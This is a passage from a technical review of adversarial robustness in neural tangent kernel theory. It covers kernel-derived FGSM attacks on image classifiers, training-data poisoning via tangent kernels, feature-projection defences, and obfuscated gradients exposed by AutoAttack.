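The paper averages the loss over the training data, so training until time $t^*$ keeps the features with eigenvalues above roughly $n/t^*$. With $d = 1$, $s = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, $t^*$ is 100 and the cut-off is 10.

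Photographs don't fit these assumptions well. For CIFAR-10, $d = 3{,}072$, so the theorem would require a function with smoothness above 1,536. The inputs would also have to fill the whole cube, including the regions where every image looks like static.

If training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which is also the fully trained kernel prediction. This function has the smallest norm of all those in the kernel's function space that match every training label exactly. For Gaussian noise and a bounded $f^*$, the paper proves that the interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(n r^d)$ once $n$ is large enough. The attack radius $r$ may shrink as $n$ grows, provided that $n r^d$ still tends to infinity.

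The logarithm arises because the adversary can move the test input to whichever training input within reach has the largest error. The interpolant reproduces the noise at each of these inputs, and their number is roughly proportional to $n r^d$. Among $m$ independent Gaussian errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the largest squared error is about $2\sigma^2 \ln m$ when $m$ is large.

This argument would apply to any model that fits noisy labels exactly, but it involves a different kind of brittle feature from the ones Tsilivis and Kempe found. Features that fit noise do not help on new inputs, so removing them does not reduce accuracy there. In the four-point example, the labels contain no noise, but useful non-robust features still make the model fragile.

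The paper also shows that the risk is already this high at any time after $n^{6/d + 1}$. With $d = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this time is $10^{21}$, compared with the optimal stopping time of 100 in the example above. The theorems do not cover the times in between. The proof relies on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix being proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs, since patterns that separate near-duplicates are the slowest to learn.

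This vulnerability can have causes other than small eigenvalues. The paper considers a modified kernel, adapted from Haas and colleagues (2023), which adds a very narrow spike of height $n^{-1/5}$ around each input. Exact interpolation with this kernel predicts well on average for large $n$, but its adversarial risk also grows at least as fast as $\log(n r^d)$. The spikes raise every eigenvalue to roughly $n^{-1/5}$ or more. Without them, the smallest eigenvalue in one dimension would be around $n^{-2}$. But the spikes also make the kernel distance jump as soon as the input moves, so the model is unstable despite its larger eigenvalues.

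*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* tracks the exact kernel solution during training on a noisy sine wave, a noisy function of five variables and a medical dataset for predicting the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. With attack radii of 0.02 and 0.05, the adversarial risk first falls and then rises on all three. It rises drastically on the sine wave and levels off at a high value on the other two. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten noisy points, shows the same pattern. Its output is a smooth curve close to the true function at the best stopping time, but has sharp peaks at the noisy training points by the end of training.

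## Attacks computed from the kernel without the trained network

For a network in the lazy regime, the kernel formula predicts the average output at any point in training. Differentiating that formula with respect to the input gives the gradient for FGSM, so an attacker can compute adversarial examples without seeing the trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe derived this attack and tried it on networks of large but finite width.

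### The one-step attack

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss given earlier holds for any function, so it also applies to the kernel prediction $f_t$ at any training time $t$:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_t(x), y) = -y\, \sigma\left(-y f_t(x)\right) \nabla_x f_t(x).$$

FGSM uses only signs, and the sigmoid factor is always positive, which leaves

$$\tilde{x} = x - y\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x f_t(x)\right).$$

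Tsilivis and Kempe call this the optimal one-step attack. It is optimal for the linear approximation to $f_t$ around $x$, but if $f_t$ is nonlinear within the perturbation limit, another perturbation may be more effective.

The gradient of the prediction is a weighted sum of kernel gradients:

$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \sum_{j=1}^n c_j\, \nabla_x \Theta(x, x_j), \quad \text{with} \quad c = \Theta(X, X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta\, \Theta(X, X)\, t}\right) Y.$$

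The coefficients $c_j$ do not depend on the image under attack, so the attacker computes them once and reuses them. For the two-layer kernel with a frozen last layer, the remaining factor also has a formula. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between $x$ and $x_j$, then

$$\nabla_x \Theta(x, x_j) = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta_j}{2\pi}\right) x_j + \frac{\cos\theta_j}{2\pi \sin\theta_j} \left(x_j - \frac{\|x_j\|}{\|x\|} \cos\theta_j\; x\right).$$

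With two training inputs, the attack can be computed by hand. Let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ have label $+1$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ have label $-1$. The Gram matrix is half the identity, so $c = (2, -2)$ at the end of training. At the new input $(0.8, 0.6)$, which belongs to class $+1$, the prediction is about $0.21$ and its gradient is about $(1.06, -1.06)$. A step with $\epsilon = 0.11$ moves the input to $(0.69, 0.71)$, which is closer to $x_2$ than to $x_1$, and the prediction turns negative. A sufficiently wide network of this type, started near zero and trained on the same two points, should also misclassify the moved input.

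The attack formula contains the label $y$ of the image under attack. An attacker who does not know $y$ can use the sign of $f_t(x)$ instead, which differs from $y$ only on images that the kernel already misclassifies.

With $k$ classes, the kernel formula returns one output $f_{t,r}$ for each class $r$, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities $p_r = e^{f_{t,r}} / \sum_s e^{f_{t,s}}$. The attack becomes

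$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{r \neq y} p_r \left(\nabla_x f_{t,r}(x) - \nabla_x f_{t,y}(x)\right)\right).$$

Each term raises the output for one wrong class relative to the correct one, in proportion to that wrong class's probability. For kernel regression these probabilities are nearly uniform, because the training targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes, even a perfect output gives the correct class a probability of only 23% and each wrong class 8.5%, so the attack pushes towards all nine wrong classes about equally. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive a version that targets whichever wrong class can gain most on the correct one, and report that such alternatives made little difference in practice.

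### What the attacker must know

To compute the attack, the attacker needs the network's architecture, training images and labels. The architecture, which here includes the relative scale of the random starting weights in each layer, determines the kernel. If the network stopped training early, the attacker also needs to know roughly how long it trained. None of this depends on the trained weights, so the attacker could prepare the attack before training begins.

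Security researchers usually classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, such as ordinary FGSM or PGD, the attacker has the weights and computes the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and uses its outputs either to estimate the gradient or to train a substitute network.

| Attack | Weights of the target | Queries to the target | Training data of the target | What the attacker fits |
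| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Nothing |
| Black-box, estimated gradient | Not needed | Often many | Not needed | Nothing |
| Black-box, substitute network | Not needed | Usually needed | Similar data is enough | A second network |
| Kernel attack | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, with labels | A kernel regression |

Tsilivis and Kempe describe the kernel attack as akin to a "training free" substitution attack. It is training free in that it doesn't train a model by gradient descent, but solving for the coefficients $c$ still fits a kernel model to the whole training set, and the attack uses that model as the substitute.

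The kernel attack requires the training data and the network's design, so it suits models trained on public datasets with a known design. In the lazy regime, keeping such a model's weights secret or retraining it from a new random start would give little protection, because the kernel stays the same. The attack is harder to mount than a black-box one when a company offers a classifier over the internet, since the company has to answer queries but can keep its training data private.

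### The transfer experiment

To find out whether the attack works on actual networks, Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks of rectified linear units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, A \max(Wx, 0),$$

with $m = 1{,}000$ or $10{,}000$ hidden units. The entries of $A$ are random signs that stay frozen. The entries of $W$ start as Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. The tasks were all ten MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 cars and aeroplanes, with 5,000 training images of each. For each task and width, they trained three networks from different random seeds for 100,000 epochs, with the squared loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and the full training set in every step. These choices keep the networks close to the lazy regime.

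To compare the kernel with the network, they computed the cosine similarity of the two loss gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also measured the network's robust accuracy, once on FGSM examples computed from its own weights and once on examples computed from the kernel.

The kernel's gradients and the network's gradients stayed strongly aligned throughout training. Adversarial examples computed from the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as examples computed from the network itself, and both eventually drove robust accuracy to 0%. Knowing the trained weights therefore gave an attacker almost no advantage on these tasks.

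The car and aeroplane task provides stronger evidence than MNIST because its robust accuracy declines during training and stays similar under the two attacks as it falls. The MNIST plot of robust accuracy covers only the range from 0% to 2%, so both attacks already fooled the network on almost every image at the earliest epochs shown. At an attack limit of 0.3, a much cruder approximation of the gradient might have done the same.

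The similarity of the gradients is stronger evidence than the attacks' effect because it compares the attacks themselves. On MNIST, the axis for cosine similarity runs from 0.70 to 1.00. If the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero, the kernel's FGSM perturbation shifts the network's output, to first order, by $s$ times as much as the network's own perturbation, where $s$ is the cosine similarity. At $s = 0.7$, the two perturbations would agree in sign on about 75% of the pixels, and the kernel's attack would shift the output 70% as much. That can easily be enough to change the prediction when the network's own attack shifts the output more than needed.

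Two details of the measurement make the kernel's gradients look slightly closer to the network's. Tsilivis and Kempe matched the time scales by hand, pairing epoch 1,000 of the network's training with a chosen kernel time and scaling the other times in proportion. They also subtracted the network's initial output $f_0$ before comparing gradients. A deployed network's output includes $f_0$, whose gradient depends on the random starting weights and is unknown to the attacker. The small starting weights limit this effect here, but it could matter more with larger ones.

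### Why adversarial examples transfer between networks

Networks trained from different seeds had very similar gradients, which clustered around the kernel's gradient. Tsilivis and Kempe interpret this as an instance of transferability, at least between networks of the same architecture. If the networks all learn nearly the same function, an example that misleads one will usually mislead the others.

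They suggest that the explanation may extend to networks of different depths, since the kernel of a deep fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel one layer shallower. Their experiment does not test this, because every attack in it uses the kernel of the target's own architecture. How much weaker the attack becomes with the kernel of a different architecture remains an open question.

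This account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute transfer to brittle features that different networks learn from similar data. The kernel attack makes the shared features explicit, because $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ is the sum of the kernel features' gradients, each multiplied by $1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$. Two networks with the same kernel and training data have the same feature gradients and multipliers. The multipliers also account for why Tsilivis and Kempe's pictures of the loss gradient for one CIFAR-10 photograph are coherent early in training and look like noise later, as expected if features with large eigenvalues appear first and those with small eigenvalues are added afterwards.

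### Where the attack should stop working

The experiment covers shallow, very wide networks on small tasks. Tsilivis and Kempe say the claim of white-box strength needs in-depth study across architectures, kernels and datasets.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) shows that a single gradient step can find adversarial examples for networks trained in the lazy regime. Tsilivis and Kempe add that the attacker can compute this step without the network's weights.

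Outside the lazy regime, the fixed kernel no longer determines the trained network, so the argument that attacks computed from it will transfer no longer holds. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the kernel then moves towards the target function during training. An attacker could in principle use the changed kernel. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that some infinitely wide networks outside the lazy regime are also kernel machines, but their kernels depend on the training data and take extra computation to find.

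Memory and compute are further obstacles. The Gram matrix has $n^2$ entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes up 0.4 gigabytes for 10,000 images and four terabytes for a million. Each attack also needs the kernel's derivative for every training image, which takes little compute with a formula like the one above but a lot for deep convolutional kernels. For architectures without a closed formula, Tsilivis and Kempe propose averaging the empirical kernels of a few randomly initialised networks and differentiating them automatically, which still requires no training.

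### Altering the training data instead

A year earlier, Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, had used the kernel to change the training images instead of the test images, so that a network trained on them fails on clean inputs. The method is meant for a data owner who publishes images for people to look at but does not want anyone to train a model on them. The labels stay correct and the changes are small, so the images can still be used for other purposes.

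The attacker looks for a table $P$ of changes to the training images, each within the limit, that makes the trained model as bad as possible on a separate validation set. For ordinary networks this is a nested problem: every candidate $P$ requires a new round of training, and improving $P$ by gradient ascent requires differentiating through all of that training. The kernel formula replaces the inner round of training by a single expression. With $X_v$ and $Y_v$ for the validation images and labels and $\hat{X} = X + P$ for the altered training images, the problem becomes

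$$\max_{\|P\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(\Theta(X_v, \hat{X})\, \Theta(\hat{X}, \hat{X})^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta\, \Theta(\hat{X}, \hat{X})\, t}\right) Y,\; Y_v\right).$$

Yuan and Wu solve it with ten steps of projected gradient ascent, as in PGD, but applied to the training set. Tsilivis and Kempe later used the same limits on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Yuan and Wu build the kernels of two infinitely wide networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, and then train quite different networks on the altered images. They compare their attack with two earlier ones, Return Favor Attack (RFA) and DeepConfuse, which use finite networks to compute their changes. The figures below are averages over five runs for the convolutional kernel at its best setting of $t$.

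| Training images | Network trained on them | Clean accuracy, original images | After RFA | After DeepConfuse | After the kernel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Fully connected, ReLU | 97.87% | 84.15% | 17.50% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 91.92% | 89.54% | 41.10% | 33.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 92.71% | 90.50% | 54.99% | 37.79% |
| ImageNet, two classes | ResNet18 | 99.80% | 96.00% | 92.80% | 76.40% |

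The ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are ordinary deep networks, trained with the cross-entropy loss, a learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. So perturbations computed from a tangent kernel can affect networks well outside the setting where the kernel describes them exactly. Accuracy on MNIST is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network has learned something systematically misleading rather than merely failing to learn. The effect is weakest on the two ImageNet classes, bulbuls and jellyfish, where accuracy is 76%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

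The attack's strength depends heavily on the training time $t$ in the formula. With the convolutional kernel on CIFAR-10, $t = 8$ lowers ResNet18's accuracy to 33.29%, while the limit of infinite training leaves it at 81.45%. Yuan and Wu point out that people stop training early, so a change that would only do harm after very long training never takes effect. A small $t$ confines the attack to kernel features with large eigenvalues, which the target learns first. The perturbations for small $t$ are therefore simple, coarse patterns, while those for infinite $t$ are fine-grained.

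Another ablation shows that the damage comes from changes coordinated across many images. To save memory, Yuan and Wu split the training set into blocks and compute the changes for each block separately. With the fully connected kernel and blocks of one image, ResNet18 still reaches 89.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy falls to 80.34% with blocks of 100, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. Computing the changes for the whole dataset takes about five hours with the largest blocks. The attack also requires control over most of the data, because a network trained on enough unaltered images learns from those and loses little accuracy.

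### Later tests on ordinary networks

The recent tests of tangent-kernel attacks on ordinary networks concern Yuan and Wu's method. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images altered by each of eight methods. The kernel attack left the network with 55.32% accuracy on clean test images. Four of the other attacks reduced accuracy to between 30% and 48%. One of these was the error-minimizing attack (30.76%), which adds noise that makes the training images too easy for the network to learn anything from them.

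The protection is also easy to remove. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a VGG19 network on the altered images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it reached 83.41% accuracy, close to the roughly 85% they report for unaltered data. They also cite earlier work in which a linear transformation of the images raised a ResNet18's accuracy from 40.78% to 82.21%.

A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, fits the labels of 99.79% of the altered training images but only 48.04% of the originals. This suggests that the attack plants a simple pattern for each class, and that the network learns the pattern instead of the images' content. On the altered training set, the pattern behaves much like a useful non-robust feature, since it predicts the label and adversarial training largely suppresses it. But a planted pattern can also be robust. The One-Pixel Shortcut attack, which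 changes a single pixel for each class, still limited the adversarially trained network to 12.20% accuracy, presumably because it changes that pixel by far more than 4/255.

For the attack on test images, no comparable study from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The nearest is *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026), which uses tangent-kernel theory to predict a language model's input gradient from its hidden states. The method speeds up FGSM on ordinary finite networks but requires access to the trained model's internals, which the kernel attack was meant to avoid.

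## Defences that keep only the stable directions

If features with large eigenvalues tend to withstand attack and many of the others do not, an obvious defence is to discard the non-robust features and predict with the rest. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this directly on the kernel, without further training.

### Keeping the most robust kernel features

They ranked the features by their individual accuracy under FGSM and built a series of reduced models, each using only the $r$ highest-ranked features. If $S_r$ is the set of those features, the reduced Gram matrix keeps their eigenvectors with the original eigenvalues, and the reduced model is the sum of the features in the set:

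$$\Theta'_r = \sum_{i \in S_r} \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^\top, \qquad f'_r(x) = \Theta(x, X)^\top\, (\Theta'_r)^{-1}\, Y = \sum_{i \in S_r} f_i(x).$$

(The matrix $\Theta'_r$ has only $r$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the "inverse" inverts those and leaves the others at zero.)

Refitting the reduced model by least squares would not change it. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the $r$ features already give the best fit to the training labels that their eigenvectors allow. Training with a different loss or against an adversary could give the features different weights.

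Tsilivis and Kempe ran the test on fully connected kernels with one to five layers, keeping at most 14 or 30 features. They measured clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD. Attacks computed from the reduced model itself matter most, since an attacker who knows about the defence would use them. Perturbations computed from the full kernel are partly aimed at features that the reduced model no longer has.

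Removing the non-robust features helps somewhat when the task is to tell cars from aeroplanes. The reduced models keep some accuracy under attack, and their robustness peaks at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, Tsilivis and Kempe could not reach non-trivial accuracy without compromising robustness. They conclude that the robust features of ordinarily trained models are unlikely to be enough for robust classification, and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary, at least for the models they tested.

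The failure on MNIST has two possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. The first is the number of classes. A single kernel feature can predict only two of the ten digits, so a useful model has to combine many features, and each additional one is another that the attacker can change. The second is the attack limit, which is nearly ten times larger than on CIFAR-10. Repeating the test on two digits at the same limit, or on all ten at a smaller one, would show which matters more.

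The ranking is also simple, because it scores each feature alone. It does not account for how often two features disagree, and two robust features can make a poor pair if they disagree on many images.

### What removal costs in the four-point example

The four-point example shows how this happens. Each of its four features outputs 0.5 toward the correct label on three inputs and 0.5 toward the wrong label on the fourth. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.2. An input is still classified correctly under attack if the output toward its label is larger than the largest shift the attacker can cause. An output of zero counts as an error.

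| Features kept | Output in the direction of the label, $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Largest shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.05 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 | 100% | 25% |
| All four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 100% | 0% |

Feature 2 is robust on its own, but adding it to feature 1 lowers both clean and robust accuracy. The two features have outputs of equal size and opposite sign on $x_3$ and $x_4$, so they cancel. Adding feature 3 makes the model classify both inputs correctly, which brings clean accuracy to 100%. But feature 3 is brittle. With it in the model, the attacker can shift the output by 1.25, which is enough to cause misclassification of three of the four inputs.

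Part of this loss comes from either keeping a feature in full or dropping it entirely. Early stopping, which shrinks the brittle features, reached 100% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy on the same four points. But no choice of multipliers for the four features gives higher robust accuracy while still classifying every clean input correctly, because the two robust features don't contain enough information to determine the labels of both $x_3$ and $x_4$.

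### Projecting the last layer of a trained network

Robust Feature Inference, the defence proposed by Singh and colleagues, applies a similar idea to ordinary deep networks. It treats a trained network as a fixed feature map followed by a linear layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of $p$ activations in the penultimate layer and $\beta_c$ the output weights for class $c$, so that the network's output for that class is $\beta_c^\top \phi(x)$. The defence takes four steps, all of them after training:

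1. Compute the matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top$ from the training images. Singh and colleagues call it the covariance, although it does not subtract the mean.
2. Find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
3. For each class, score every eigenvector by $s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i (\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$ and select the $K$ with the highest scores.
4. Pool the selections of all classes as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{U}$, and replace the output weights $\beta$ by $\tilde{U}\tilde{U}^\top \beta$.

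The last step removes the part of the output weights that lies outside the selected directions. This doesn't change the network's size and barely changes its speed. On a large WideResNet-34-10, Singh and colleagues measured 0.87 milliseconds per image with the defence and 0.86 without it. Two rival defences that adapt the input or the model to each test image took 6.84 and 1.66 milliseconds.

They set $K$ to the number of classes, because the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ drop sharply after that many. They connect the drop to neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained network to map all images of a class to nearly the same point in the penultimate layer. With ten classes, there are then only about ten distinct points. Applying the projection one layer earlier lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 42.20% to 36.06%.

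### What the score selects

Singh and colleagues present $s_c(u_i)$ as a measure of robustness. They define the robustness of a set of directions as the average of the label times the class output when an attacker makes the worst change of Euclidean length at most $\Delta$. If $M$ is the projection onto those directions, they prove that this quantity is at least

$$\beta_c^\top \Sigma M \beta_c - L \Delta\, \|M\|\, \|\beta_c\| \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \beta_c^\top \Sigma \beta_c}.$$

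Here $L$ bounds how fast $\phi$ can change with the input, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the label noise. The first term is the sum of the scores of the selected directions. The second term is the penalty for the attack, which is the same for every projection because $\|M\| = 1$.

The scores are never negative, so adding a direction can only raise the bound. The bound is therefore highest when $M$ keeps every direction, and it gives no reason to discard any. Singh and colleagues define the information in a feature as the average of the label times the output on clean inputs, and prove that this information equals the same sum of scores. A useful non-robust feature has high information by definition, so it also gets a high score.

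In the four-point example, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 4, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0025, and the output weights are 0.25, 1, 5 and 10. All four features score exactly 0.25, so the score cannot distinguish feature 1, which keeps all its accuracy under attack, from feature 4, which loses all of it.

For a linear model one can replace the bound by the exact value. The penalty is then $\Delta$ times the length of the projected weights $M\beta_c$ when the labels are $\pm 1$, and it falls when a direction with a large weight goes. With $\Delta = 0.2$:

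| Features kept | Sum of scores | Exact robustness | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −2.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −1.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | −0.27 | −1.50 |
| All four | 1.00 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

Keeping only the two robust features is better according to the exact value, but keeping all four features is better according to the bound. A selection rule based on the exact expression would trade off each direction's score against its weight. If two directions had the same score, the rule would select the one with the larger eigenvalue.

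The defence can still help in practice. Directions with low scores contribute little to the clean prediction, but an attacker can use them to move the output. Removing them reduces accuracy only slightly and leaves the attacker fewer directions to use. This would explain small gains, especially in networks whose main directions are already robust.

### Gains under PGD

Singh and colleagues applied the defence to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, with $K = 10$. The attack was 40-step PGD with a limit of $8/255$, computed against the defended network.

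| Training | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 91.86% → 91.26% | 44.76% → 46.95% |
| TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% |

Interpolated adversarial training uses attacked images and blended pairs of clean images. TRADES uses the usual loss on clean images plus a penalty for changes in the output under attack.

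The defence lowers the ordinarily trained network's clean accuracy by 6.75 points, and the attack still succeeds on more than 95% of the images. For the adversarially trained networks, the defence raises accuracy under attack by between one and about two points and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point.

A further test casts doubt on the baselines. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who uses adversarial examples made against a different network. Yet examples made against the projected version of the PGD-trained network lowered the original's accuracy to 34.80%, while attacking the original directly lowered it only to 42.20%. For a network adversarially trained with a loss devised by Carlini and Wagner, the corresponding accuracies were 3.92% and 40.01%. PGD had therefore overstated how robust the original networks were. Singh and colleagues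 take the result as evidence that their defence does not work by hiding useful gradients. That is a reasonable reading for the projected networks in this test, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

Their larger reported gains, of roughly four to nine points, come after temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's outputs by one constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. The division doesn't change which class has the largest output, so it cannot make a network more robust, but it does change the gradient that PGD follows.

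Under the attack computed from it, the scaled and projected version of the PGD-trained network kept 50.08% accuracy, seven points more than the 42.96% that the scaled original kept under examples made against the original. Under those same examples, the projected version kept only 41.38%, so the gain disappears under the stronger of the two attacks.

### Gains under AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a more demanding test that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them:

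- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximizes the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss built from differences between the outputs, which rescaling the outputs does not affect.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
- Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

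Singh et al. used it on models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. The four CIFAR-10 models below come from Carmon et al., Engstrom et al., Rice et al. and Wang et al. All use a limit of $8/255$ and $K = 10$.

| Model | AutoAttack accuracy, original | AutoAttack accuracy, projected | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.53% | 60.72% | +1.19 |
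| Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 49.25% | 50.75% | +1.50 |
| Rice and colleagues (2020) | 53.42% | 54.64% | +1.22 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 67.31% | 67.29% | −0.02 |

Some of these figures must be wrong, because accuracy under all four AutoAttack attacks can't exceed accuracy under any one of them. The projected Carmon model scores 60.72% under AutoAttack but 60.21% under FAB alone. If the FAB figure is correct, the gain is at most 0.68 points. The Rice model has the same problem before any projection, with 53.42% under AutoAttack and 50.12% under APGD-CE.

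The figures for the Engstrom and Wang models are consistent with those for the separate attacks. They suggest an effect of 0 to 1.5 points, with no gain for the strongest of the four models. Singh and colleagues also searched for the best $K$ for each model, which raised the Wang model to 67.50%, though choosing the best of several settings tends to overstate the result slightly.

### How the two removal experiments fit together

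The two studies start from different networks, which may explain why one reports that robust features are not enough and the other reports consistent gains from keeping them. Tsilivis and Kempe remove features from the kernel of an ordinarily trained network and test whether the remaining features classify robustly. Singh and colleagues mostly apply their projection to networks that adversarial training has already made more robust. Their one network trained ordinarily on ordinary data has less than 5% robust accuracy after the projection, which agrees with the kernel experiment.

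The operations are mathematically similar. If only the last layer of a network is trained, its tangent kernel is $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$, and each eigenvector of the penultimate-layer matrix $\Sigma$ with a non-zero eigenvalue corresponds to an eigenvector of that kernel's Gram matrix. Projecting the output weights therefore keeps some of the features of a last-layer kernel. The main difference is that training determines $\phi$, so $\phi$ can itself be robust or brittle, whereas the architecture fixes the kernel of a very wide network in the lazy regime.

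The selection rules also differ. Tsilivis and Kempe test robustness directly by attacking each feature and measuring the result. Singh and colleagues score each direction by its usefulness on clean images. The two approaches could be combined by attacking each direction of the penultimate layer and ranking the directions by the outcome. Singh and colleagues instead suggest projecting onto the selected directions during training, but leave this for later work.

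### Optimizing the training data through the kernel

One can try to remove features from the data instead of from the model. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, looked for training images that would make a network robust after ordinary training. Anyone could then train a robust network on those images without adversarial training.

Their method, adv-KIP, builds on Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), an algorithm that uses kernel regression to compress a large training set into a small one. Let $X_S$ and $Y_S$ be the images and labels to optimize, and let $X_T$ and $Y_T$ be a sample of the original training data that stands in for the test set. Each round attacks $X_T$ with PGD to get $\tilde{X}_T$, and then adjusts $X_S$ and $Y_S$ by a gradient step to reduce the error on the attacked images:

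$$\min_{X_S,\, Y_S} \left\| Y_T - \Theta(\tilde{X}_T, X_S)\, \Theta(X_S, X_S)^{-1}\, Y_S \right\|_2.$$

Like Yuan and Wu's attack on training data, adv-KIP uses the kernel formula in place of a full training run, but it does so to make the model withstand attacks rather than fail.

The results for kernel regression itself looked promising. With a three-layer fully connected kernel and 40,000 MNIST images, the original data gave 98.46% clean accuracy and 0.07% robust accuracy. The optimized images, which still look like the originals, gave 97.67% and 42.94%. A convolutional kernel with only 5,000 optimized images reached 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% robust accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the best fully connected kernel reached 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% robust accuracy. Data sets from the original KIP algorithm gave no robustness, so compression alone does not explain the improvement.

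Finite networks trained on the optimized images did even better under PGD. A small convolutional network on MNIST kept 97.17% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 95.82% for the same network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network kept 67.03%, more than twice the 31.49% it kept after adversarial training. The kernel used to optimize the images was much simpler than these networks and kept only 36.30%.

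### The robustness disappears under stronger attacks

Tsilivis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on the same networks. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 97.17% to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained version kept an accuracy of 88.77%. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks also fell to almost zero.

They suspected that the problem was not specific to adv-KIP, so they repeated the test with "robustified" images made by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack (AA), with perturbations limited to $8/255$.

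| Network | adv-KIP images, PGD | adv-KIP images, AA | Robustified images, PGD | Robustified images, AA | Adversarial training, PGD | Adversarial training, AA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional | 67.03% | 0.00% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 49.06% | 0.89% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 53.18% | 0.27% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
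| ResNet20 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

In several rows, networks trained normally on altered images appear more robust than adversarially trained networks under PGD, but they are always less robust under AutoAttack. The networks trained on altered images had learned to defeat PGD without becoming robust. The exception is ResNet20, which was fragile even under PGD, and Tsilivis and colleagues could not explain why.

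They attribute the failure to obfuscated gradients, the name Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave to cases where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Most earlier cases involved defences that added randomness or non-differentiable steps to the model. Here the architecture and training procedure are ordinary, and the training data alone produces the effect.

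During training, the loss and its input gradient both shrink towards zero on images that the network classifies correctly and grow on images that it gets wrong. The network becomes extremely confident on nearly every test image, including the ones it misclassifies. With the adv-KIP images on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD starts to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss has already reached zero. In an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the loss falls on all images together and confidence stays below accuracy.

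A small gradient would not by itself stop FGSM or PGD, because both use only the signs of its entries. The signs would also have to be unhelpful to the attack, which can happen if the gradient is so small that rounding errors determine them, or if it describes the loss only in a tiny region around the image. The Square attack avoids both problems because it needs no gradient.

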